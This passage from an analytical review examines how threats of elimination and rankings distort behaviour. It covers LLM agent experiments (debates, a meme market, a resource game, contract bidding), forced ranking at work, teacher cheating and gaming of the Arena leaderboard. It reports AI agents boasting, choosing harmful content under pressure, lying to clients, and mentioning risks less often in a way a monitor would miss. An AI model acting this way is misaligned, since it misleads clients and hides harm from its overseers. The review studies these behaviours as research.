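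| Condition | Search: over-competition | Search: accuracy | Proposals: over-competition | Proposals: factuality | Essays: over-competition | Essays: factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 agents, no threat | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 4 agents, threat | 0.19 | 0.20 | 1.15 | 0.10 | 1.18 | 0.26 |
| 4 agents, threat, fair judge | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 10 agents, threat | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
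| 10 agents, threat, fair judge | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

The threat had a much larger effect on proposals and essays than on search questions, probably because boasting is more likely to work when there is no right answer. One essay called blocking the sale of cultured meat "a Crime Against Our Future". One agent promised free software that would make any application ten times faster. Some of this exaggerated language might help a persuasive essay, but the share of accurate claims also fell by about half.

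It isn't clear which part of the prompt caused the change. The competitive version introduces rivalry, a single winner and removal together, and no version has a winner without removal. Many experiments on human cheating have the same weakness.

The fair judge is another model that scores each proposal after every round and suggests improvements. It made the debates calmer and the essays and proposals more accurate. But on the search questions, accuracy fell from 0.20 to 0.10, well below its level in debates with no threat. *The Hunger Game Debate* suggests that the judge made agents converge and discouraged the guesses that hard searches need. Over-competition is therefore itself an imperfect proxy, since a more polite debate can produce worse answers. A biased judge, which praised one agent whatever it wrote, led to more flattery.

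### Four agents and ten agents

Over-competition fell slightly on all three tasks when the group grew from four agents to ten. With only one winner, that change raises the fraction of losers, c, from 0.75 to 0.9, so over-competition should have risen if more losers meant more gaming. *The Hunger Game Debate* concludes that group size makes little difference.

This is weak evidence about c. The larger group added six other models, including four that were fairly restrained (GPT-5, ChatGPT-4o, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1), which lowers the average even if no model changed its behaviour. There was also no group of ten without the threat, so the threat's effect at that size is unknown. The prompt is also ambiguous, because it says there will be one winner but directs the threat at "the losing agent", in the singular. An agent that takes this literally would think only one competitor is at risk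 in either group, so for that agent c falls from 0.25 in the group of four to 0.1 in the group of ten.

In another version, four agents voted each round on who had made the worst proposal, and the debate continued without the loser. The published over-competition scores average 0.70 for essays and 0.59 for proposals, well below the scores under the bare threat. But scapegoating in the votes (criticising an opponent to save oneself), measured on the same scale from 0 to 4, rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.42 in the third for essays, and from 0.04 to 0.48 for proposals. The share of agents about to leave rose from a quarter to a half over those rounds, so a higher c may have encouraged sabotage. The longer debate or the removal of the weakest agents might also explain the rise in scapegoating.

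These votes also give a rough idea of what selection would favour. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had boasted the most under the bare threat. Gemini won 31% of the essay debates and 46% of the proposal debates, while Grok won 8% and 2%. The most frequent winner was o3. Four models are too few to separate the effect of boasting from that of proposal quality, but boasting didn't guarantee survival.

### An absolute floor

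In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested the threat of removal on ten models that post memes for "karma", a count of upvotes. In each round, an agent reads about a real event, then chooses a meme and an online community to post it to. Some memes are harmful, for example because they contain slurs or invented claims about a public figure. The prompt includes a warning that moderators take down edgy or offensive memes 30% of the time, and that the agent loses karma when this happens.

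In the low-pressure version, the agent has to grow its karma from 15,000 to 25,000. In the high-pressure version, the target is 50,000, the prompt describes a losing streak as the result of cautious play, and the agent faces elimination if its karma falls below 10,000. An appendix instead describes elimination as a penalty for missing the target. Both thresholds are absolute, so the experimenters don't set the fraction of losers.

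All ten models chose harmful memes more often under high pressure, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. The increase ranged from 6.9 points for Mistral Small to 26.3 for Qwen3-235B. The agreement between models is stronger evidence than any single figure. For instance, GPT-5.1's rates of 39.13% and 60.87% match 9 and 14 out of 23, although Sakib and colleagues give the sample as 98 events and use that number to calculate the uncertainty. "Harmful" is also a broad label, since they sorted 380 such choices by hand and judged 152 genuinely harmful and 228 merely edgy.

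The agents made these choices from the start, with no clear trend over the rounds. They were responding to the description of the game rather than learning from experience that harmful memes gave them an advantage.

### The elimination rule

Sakib and colleagues ran three models on the same 33 events, changing one part of the prompt at a time to find out which part of the pressure mattered.

| Change to the prompt | Change in harmful choices, percentage points | 95% interval |
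|---|---|---|
| Urge the agent to maximise karma | −2.0 | −12.2 to +8.2 |
| Add threatening language only | −3.0 | −10.1 to +3.0 |
| Raise the target, no elimination | −1.0 | −10.2 to +8.2 |
| Add an elimination rule in calm language | +9.2 | +1.0 to +17.3 |
| Add aggressive wording to the elimination rule | +2.0 | −7.1 to +11.1 |

They conclude that the elimination rule, not the reward or the threatening language, causes the increase. That is the best reading of the table, but the intervals are wide enough to allow an elimination effect of one point and a reward effect of eight. An earlier test on the same three models also pointed to elimination, with a larger estimate of about 20 points on top of a higher target. In that test, adding a losing streak to the prompt took GPT-5.1 from 16.7 points above its low-pressure rate to 2.8 points below it. Because a change of wording can shift the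 results that much, the size of any single effect means little.

Self-preservation doesn't seem necessary for the harmful choices. When the model advised a client under the same pressure instead of investing for itself, it recommended harmful memes 9.1 points more often. The models may treat an elimination rule as a sign that the target matters more than anything else in the prompt.

The threat also changed what agents wrote about their choices. GPT-5.1 mentioned harm or risk every time it chose a harmful meme under low pressure, but only 43% of the time under high pressure. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 100% to 46%, and several other models' rates also fell, though Gemma 3 27B's rose from 29% to 39%. Models could still recognise the harm when they were shown 92 of these memes on their own. They called 81 harmful, but had acknowledged harm for only 49 of them under pressure in the market.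 The drop was smaller when agents were advising a client. The measure is crude because it searches for 30 words, such as "risky", "dark" and "ban", and it agrees only moderately with model judges that read the same passages. Even so, a monitor that relies on agents to state their concerns would have missed many of the harmful choices.

### Harm that didn't pay

Harmful memes earned little more than half as much karma on average as harmless ones posted to the right community, though the agents seem to have assumed they earned more. A harmless meme averaged about 4,500 karma. A harmful one earned about 5,100 if it stayed up and lost about 3,400 if moderators took it down, which averages roughly 2,550 with a 30% chance of removal.

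The agents here didn't need a big win, so they lacked the reason that contest theory gives competitors far below a threshold to accept a poor average. In the example prompt for the high-pressure version, the agent needs 1,365 karma a round, which a harmless meme would easily earn in the right community. GPT-5.1 finished with about 67,600 karma when its target was 25,000, but only about 23,200 when its target was 50,000. Returns fell under high pressure for six of the ten models and rose for four.

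Sakib and colleagues also ran a tournament in which all ten models saw a live leaderboard, but no rule removed the lowest-ranked. The three models that chose harmful memes least often, in 22% to 23% of rounds, took the top three places. The two that chose them most often, in 88% and 92%, came last. Those two models were also weaker in other ways and sometimes misunderstood the event. But for nine of the ten models, harmful choices earned less on average than harmless ones, so ability can't explain the whole result.

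Replacing the bottom half of this leaderboard with copies of the top half would have cut the average rate of harmful choices from 46% to 29%. In the single-agent runs, the threat of elimination raised the rate by 15 percentage points. The same kind of competition can therefore make agents more harmful through incentives while removing harmful agents through selection. Agents under threat do what they believe will save them, which may not be the behaviour that selection favours.

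This conflict comes from the payoffs the designers chose. They calculated that harmful memes would become competitive if moderators removed fewer than about 9% of them, and selection might then favour the same choices as the threat does.

Experience didn't correct the agents' mistake. After moderators took down one of its posts, an agent chose a harmful meme 63% of the time, compared with 35% after a round without a removal. Sakib and colleagues take this as evidence that punishment doesn't deter. Part of the gap may arise because agents that post more harmful memes also have more posts taken down. But in a separate test, raising the stated removal risk to 50% didn't reduce harmful choices either.

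### Six agents and an overseer

In the simulation by Kumar and colleagues, the overseer actually removes the lowest contributor every ten turns. Six agents in two teams gather wood, stone and gems for building projects on a small grid, and the removals leave two agents after turn 40. An agent can also attack another, with a 25% chance of killing it, or steal its resources. All the agents use the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, and the experiment compares four sets of rules for them to follow.

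| Rules | Aggressive actions | Messages and gifts | Project completion | Agents left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage opponents, hoard, protect yourself | 33.6% | 10.2% | 26% | 0% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0% | 62.2% | 30% | 33% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.6% | 54.7% | 51% | 33% |
| Found by evolutionary search | 0% | 0.9% | 91% | 33% |

Despite the incentive to harm rivals, attacks were common only when the rules required them. Claude's rules allowed attacks that were "absolutely necessary", and the agents hardly ever made one. The share of agents at risk doubled from one in six at the first removal to one in three at the last, and agents with rules against harm still never attacked. The threat of removal alone therefore doesn't make this model violent. The experiment has no version without removals and none without rules, so it can't show how much the threat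 contributed to anything else.

When the rules ordered sabotage, the agents followed them and killed one another until none remained, even though the overseer would have left two alive.

A program produced the best rules by testing each set on a complete society, keeping the better sets and having a language model revise them. This process resembled Muir's selection of whole families of hens. The winning set begins by ordering agents to deposit any useful resource immediately. Agents with the helpful, harmless and honest rules often announced that they had found wood when they could have been delivering it. Because the overseer counted deposits, the proxy was almost the same as the goal, and an agent working to stay alive was also working for the team. The peace was partly a result of the program's scoring, which rewarded completion and survival and deducted points for conflict.

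The description allows each agent one action per turn and one unit per gathering action. A group of six that loses a member every ten turns has only 180 turns in total, so it can gather at most 180 units, but completing 91% of the projects would take more than 250. Either the description or the completion figures must be wrong, so the ranking of the four rule sets is safer to use than the sizes of the gaps between them.

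### Agents that rewrite their own strategies

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, studied what agents learn from losing. Two agents bid for a contract, and GPT-4o, playing the client, chooses between them. In one example, the client has 5,000 dollars and 14 days. One bidder is cheap but needs 21 days, and the other is quick but costs 6,500 dollars, so neither can truthfully promise what the client wants. The loser misses the contract but stays in the competition. After a session, one bidder reflects on why it won or lost and rewrites its instructions once.

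When the prompt didn't mention deception, the six models' win rates rose from 2–10% before the rewrite to 20–48% after it. The share of turns containing a lie also rose, from 64% to 78% for GPT-5, for example. Ying and colleagues describe deception as emerging spontaneously and call it an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no rare alternative can displace. Their results don't support claims this strong. The models already lied in at least 84% of sessions before rewriting anything, so the lying didn't begin with the rewrite. A single rewrite by one bidder also can't show whether honest newcomers could spread through a population of liars.

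The rise in win rates is also hard to interpret. The "before" figures match those from contests in which each bidder sent a single message. In those contests no bidder won more than 12% of the time, even though the client was told to name one of the two as the winner.

The multi-round contests between pairs of models, held before any rewriting, are a better indication of what this client rewards. In 11 of 14 match-ups, the model that won more often told more lies per session, but the gap was never more than half a lie. That model lied in a larger share of its turns in only 8 match-ups. Selection by this client would favour liars, but probably only slightly. The client never learns whether the winner delivers, whereas moderators in the meme market catch some of the harm. That may be why the threat of removal and selection push behaviour in the same direction here but in opposite directions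 in the meme market.

Ying and colleagues also told some agents to win by being honest, and report that this worked for some models but transferred less well to new contracts. These agents were still permitted to deceive. Two of the three models lied in fewer turns but told more lies in total, about 5.3 per session compared with 3.7 for agents without this guidance. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether honest bidders can compete.

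### Role-play, wording and model judges

A language model may treat "you will be removed" as a cue to play a desperate contestant in a story. The advisor test fits that reading, and so does the fact that the overseer's agents readily followed whichever rules they had. Role-play can still do harm, because an agent that plays a ruthless bidder for a real company misleads a real client. But if the models were role-playing, the results are a poor guide to what an agent would do under a real threat that its prompt didn't state.

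Using models as judges adds a smaller uncertainty. Ying and colleagues checked theirs against two human experts on 50 sessions, and the humans agreed with 96% of the client's choices and with most of its verdicts on lying. *The Hunger Game Debate* reports no such check for its scores. Its questionnaire on how agents felt about losing is especially doubtful, because the answers reversed almost completely between two groups, which could be a coding error. Nearly every agent in the group of four accepted its punishment, but in the group of ten, the same four models nearly always named somebody who deserved it more.

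None of these experiments varies the fraction of losers while keeping everything else the same.

| Study | Fraction of losers, c | What else changed with c |
|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | 0.5 | c did not vary |
| *The Hunger Game Debate* | 0.75 and 0.9, if all but one lose | The models and the size of the group |
| Sakib and colleagues | Not fixed, because the threshold is absolute | Not applicable |
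| Kumar and colleagues | 0.17, rising to 0.33 | Time, and which agents remained |
| Ying and colleagues | 0.5 | c did not vary |

The missing experiment would be easy to run. Three groups, each with ten copies of the same model, could write proposals after being told that one, five or nine of the lowest-ranked copies in their group will be removed. The rest of the wording and the judge would stay the same. A fourth group would be told that removal is random, which would separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of mentioning removal. Researchers could also check whether the agents that boasted most were the ones that would have survived at each threshold.

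## Observations of workplaces, schools and AI leaderboards

Most of the language models in those experiments were threatened only in the prompt, whereas companies do dismiss people with low ratings, school staff can lose their jobs over test results, and AI developers compete for customers and investors on public leaderboards. But the organisers of these competitions choose thresholds for their own reasons, and they usually change other things at the same time. These cases are therefore better evidence of how people game a threshold than of how gaming depends on the fraction of losers.

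### Forced ranking at work

Under forced ranking, also known as stack ranking or "rank and yank", managers must put a fixed share of employees in the lowest category, and many of them then lose their jobs. The goal is a productive workforce, and the proxy is the manager's rating. The practice became known through General Electric and its chief executive Jack Welch, according to Mein-MMO's *Mark Zuckerberg’s company has laid off 3,600 employees*. Roughly the lowest tenth were at risk there, so c was about 0.1. Microsoft used a version until 2013 in which managers ranked team members against each other rather than against individual standards, LeadDev explains.

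The case for a quota is that it forces managers to identify their weakest subordinates. In ordinary reviews, managers often hesitate to call a subordinate a poor performer, as the management scholar Edward Lawler observes in MPA's *Meta’s move to cut lowest 5% reflects echoes of corporate past*. If nearly everyone gets a good rating, the company can't act on what its managers know.

Removing the lowest-rated tenth of a workforce can raise its average ability even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with true ability. The lowest-rated tenth are on average 1.75 standard deviations below the mean in rating, so they are about 1.05 below it in ability. If the company replaces them with people of average ability, mean ability rises by about a tenth of a standard deviation in the first year. Later rounds add less because most of the weakest people have already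 gone. The company also has to pay for hiring and training.

Lawler doubts that forced ranking works, partly because it can misclassify capable people in strong teams. The error rate depends heavily on the size of the group. Even if managers judge perfectly, when a company assigns people at random to teams of ten and removes the lowest in each, about 35% of those it removes will not belong to the lowest tenth of the company. If it instead ranks people in random groups of 150 and removes the lowest 15 from each, the figure is about 10%.

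Larger groups also make sabotage less useful, as contest theory predicts. But no manager knows 150 people well enough to rank them, so the ratings probably get worse.

Forced ranking, or something close to it, has returned to large technology companies. *Stack Ranking* (Ekdahl, 2025) names Meta and Amazon as examples. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff that he would "move out low performers faster", and the company dismissed about 3,600 people, or 5% of its workforce (Lake, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg warned employees to prepare for an ‘intense year,’*). In a memo that May, Meta told managers to put more people in the lowest category at the midyear review, but ruled out another company-wide cut based on performance (People Matters, *Meta prepares for future layoffs by ranking more employees as low performers*). For 2026, Meta expects to put only about 3% of employees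 in the lowest category, which earns no bonus, while top performers can earn bonuses of up to 300% (Fortune, 2026).

In about a year, Meta changed the share of employees in the lowest category, their chance of losing their jobs, and the reward for those at the top. If employees had started to work harder or undermine each other, nobody could have said which change was responsible.

A company can treat losers harshly even when they are few. Microsoft's performance cuts of January 2025 affected fewer than 1% of its 228,000 employees, but The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter on the software industry, reports that the company dismissed people on the spot without warning, some of them without severance pay.

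Outsiders cannot easily judge whether these companies removed the right people. Some of the workers whom Meta dismissed said they had received good reviews. Managers may have dismissed capable people to fill a quota, but workers with poor reviews also have less reason to discuss them in public. No one can observe what the dismissed workers would have produced had they stayed. Even if ratings were pure chance, removing the lowest tenth would raise the average past rating of those who remained by 0.2 standard deviations, which a manager could mistake for better performance.

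Mein-MMO repeats the common charge that stack ranking set teams at Microsoft against each other. That is plausible, since sabotage occurred in the laboratory contests when pay depended on relative output. However, the press reports give figures for dismissals but not for output, cooperation or sabotage.

### Pupils near the pass mark

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, a US federal law, placed great weight on how many of a school's pupils reached a proficiency level. The goal is for all pupils to learn, and the proxy is the number who pass. The pass mark is an absolute threshold, so the share who fail depends partly on how high the authorities set it.

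*Left Behind By Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2007) argues that such a rule encourages teachers to concentrate on pupils close to the mark. To see how strong this incentive can be, suppose that a pupil's score is the pupil's knowledge plus luck on the day, that the luck has a standard deviation of 1, and that extra teaching raises the expected score by 0.5.

| Expected score, relative to the pass mark | Chance of passing without extra teaching | Chance with extra teaching | Gain, percentage points |
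|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5 |
| −1 | 16% | 31% | 15 |
| −0.25 | 40% | 60% | 20 |
| +1 | 84% | 93% | 9 |
| +3 | 99.9% | 99.98% | 0.1 |

An hour with the pupil just below the pass mark raises the school's pass rate about forty times as much as an hour with the weakest pupil. If the authorities judged the school by its average score instead, the two hours would count equally.

Raising the pass mark moves this incentive to other pupils. If the mark rises by 1.25, the pupil who was 1 above it is now 0.25 below it, and extra teaching for that pupil yields a gain of 20 points instead of 9. The gain for the pupil who was 0.25 below the old mark falls from 20 points to 9. In this example, a higher failure rate changes which pupils get the teacher's attention but not how much the threshold distorts the teacher's choices.

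Neal and Schanzenbach compared Chicago test results before and after two accountability reforms, using fifth graders for the federal law and sixth graders for a similar local policy that began in 1996. The least advantaged pupils did not score higher in mathematics or reading after the reforms. The evidence of gains among the most advantaged was mixed. In slides on the paper, Neal and Schanzenbach quote a press article about how staff sorted pupils: "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass." Staff also crossed off the children who could have passed the test the next day, and worked with those who were left.

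Unlike the reports from companies, this evidence lets researchers see what happened to the losers, because pupils who fail usually stay in school and take the next test. The weakest pupils did not benefit, but the results don't show that they learned less than before. The practice is only partly gaming, since the pupils near the mark received real teaching. It helps some pupils learn, but it raises the pass rate by more than it raises learning across the school.

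### Teachers who changed the answers

Teachers can also raise scores without teaching anything. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for Chicago public school staff who had cheated on standardised tests. The stakes for staff can be high. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* mentions merit payments of up to $25,000 in California and, in other states, requirements that the entire staff of a failing school reapply for their jobs.

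Jacob and Levitt's method combines two signs of cheating. One is an unexpected jump in a classroom's scores, especially if it disappears the following year, since pupils usually keep much of what they have learned. The other is a suspicious pattern of answers within the classroom, such as the long run of identical answers that pupils of very different ability will share if a teacher fills in the same answers on many sheets. Either sign alone can have an innocent explanation, but that is much less likely when a classroom shows both.

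The method detected serious cheating in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. Relatively minor changes in incentives strongly affected how often it occurred. Jacob and Levitt warn that this kind of behaviour may result from strong incentives with bright-line rules, under which a small difference in score can have large consequences. Their warning is consistent with the anagram experiment, in which a fixed target led to more false claims than a tournament did.

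*Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes a test of its method for detecting teachers who cheat. In spring 2002, the school system retested more than 100 classrooms. Scores fell sharply in classrooms that the method had flagged as likely cheaters. Classrooms that had made large gains but looked honest kept those gains, as did classrooms chosen at random. The retest is strong evidence that the method can tell good teachers from cheats, which a search for large gains alone could not do.

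It is weaker evidence about the cheating that the method missed, because if one in twenty of the random classrooms had cheated, their average would hardly have moved. A teacher who changes a few different answers on each sheet may also leave no visible pattern, which is why the estimate is a minimum. Higher stakes could make cheats more careful, so that the detected rate fell while the true rate rose.

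### Luck at the top of a leaderboard

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks language models by popular vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and chooses the better one. The site then estimates each model's strength with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

where R is a model's strength. The goal is to find the most useful model, and the proxy is a score based on these strengths. No rule separates winners from losers, but first place brings the most attention. If that is the threshold, then with some 240 models c is above 0.99.

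Differences near the top of Arena's leaderboard are small. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model in first place beat the model in twentieth only 58% of the time. That win rate corresponds to a gap of about 56 points on Arena's scale, and luck in the votes can easily shift a score by ten or twenty. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes an analysis in which removing two votes out of 57,477 changed which model came first.

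Choosing the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result even if everyone is honest. Suppose a developer submits several identical copies of a model, and luck gives each score an error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each score is right on average, but the highest probably benefited from good luck. Its expected excess over the model's true score is 10 points multiplied by the selection intensity of a tournament of the same size, or about 6 points for two copies, 15 for ten and 20 for 27.

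The top score is also inflated when every developer submits only one model. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks with results for 173 models. The top two models each solved 79.2% of the tasks. By resampling the tasks and reranking the models each time, Xu and colleagues estimated that this score was 0.9 percentage points too high. The record had risen 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues placed 13 models in a leading group whose order the test could not determine.

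This inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. It grows when more models of similar quality compete. A crowded leaderboard therefore has a higher fraction of losers, closer scores and a top score that depends more on luck, which makes the effect of any one of these hard to isolate.

### The dispute over private testing

Developers can also choose among their own models before the public sees any of them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Arena votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025, and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants shortly before releasing Llama 4 and that Google had tested ten. A developer could see how each variant scored and publish only the best. With 27 variants, 26 would lose, which gives a c of 0.96. Several of the researchers work at Cohere,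 which has its own models on the leaderboard.

To measure the benefit, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, rejected much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can publish only the higher score benefits from the noise.

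The operators had a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing, but they report about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. The result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, and the operators objected that the amount chosen was arbitrary. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would fade as new users voted.

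The two sides were partly measuring different things. If private variants differ in real strength, picking the highest scorer selects for strength as well as luck. Suppose that true strength and luck both have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of ten variants then scores about 22 points above average, and half of that lead is real. As in the breeder's equation, only the real half remains when the model is tested again. The operators could fairly say that helping developers find their best model is useful.

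A lead that persists can still come from gaming, however. Meta entered a different Llama 4 model from the one it released to the public. The leaderboard's operators described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). The ordinary version performed significantly worse, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*. Fresh votes remove luck, but they would probably have confirmed that people liked the customised model's answers.

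Singh and colleagues also tested whether a developer could train a model specifically to do well on the leaderboard. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. The leaderboard's operators objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. Still, the experiment shows that training can raise a score of this kind without much general improvement.

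Another disagreement was over whether the site had kept private testing secret. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* had already described anonymous tests of unreleased models, and the operators say their policy had been public since March 2024. But in their reply they promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests the earlier policy had not made this clear.

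### Arena's rules in late 2026

Arena has since adopted some of the proposals in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Its latest policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, compares with them as follows.

| Proposal by Singh and colleagues | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers receive private results and can withdraw a model |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Several allowed, with no stated maximum |
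| Retire equal shares of each type of model, for example the lowest 30% | No fixed share; reasons include age, price and availability |
| Show users the models whose scores are least certain | Usually equal chances, with some adjustments |
| List all retired models | A public list |

Models stop collecting votes once they are retired. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing to users, although the site had officially retired only 47. Their proposal to retire the lowest 30% of each type would have created an explicit survival threshold. Arena retires models for other reasons besides performance, so we can't tell from its records what a cut-off based only on scores would do.

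The most important change affects models that developers tested anonymously before release. Since 18 September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these models carry a "preliminary" label after release until they have enough fresh votes. The operators had originally planned the label only for cases with more than ten private variants. If the site pools old and new votes, the part of a score due to luck halves once there are as many new votes as old ones. The inflated score still appears at launch, when it probably attracts the most attention. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also requires developers who use its early-release option to confirm that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. Arena removes models that differ, a rule aimed at cases like Llama 4.

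The organiser's incentives have also changed. In a funding announcement (LMArena, 2026), the company says it sells evaluation services to AI developers and that this business passed an annual rate of $30 million within four months. Its customers therefore include companies it ranks, so it has a reason to keep them happy. But its rankings are worth little to those companies if the public stops trusting the results.

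Other leaderboards rely more on secrecy. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private test questions more weight in its index to prevent gaming, since developers can't easily train for questions they haven't seen. But Xu and colleagues point out that secret questions don't remove the score inflation from luck, which comes from having a limited number of questions.

Hays and colleagues propose a rule that would remove most of the benefit of submitting copies. Each developer ranks its own models in advance. If the votes produce a different order, all the models involved receive the lowest of their scores. Suppose a developer submits identical copies A and B and ranks A first. If B gets lucky and scores higher, both receive A's score, so the developer gains nothing from the extra copy. The rule covers only models that developers submit publicly, and would not stop them from choosing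 among private variants beforehand.

Outsiders can't easily correct for private testing because they see only the winning variant. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, show that they would also need to know how similar the losing variants were. Variants of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so testing 27 of them is less likely to produce a high score by luck than testing 27 unrelated models. In Yang and Chen's examples, the 27 variants are equivalent to between five and nineteen independent attempts.

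On another site, the Open LLM Leaderboard, Yang and Chen checked 394 cases in which one developer's model ranked just above another's. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing, even assuming nobody had tested variants in private. For the few larger leads, Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers to report how many candidates they tried and to prove that they fixed the list of candidates before seeing any results.
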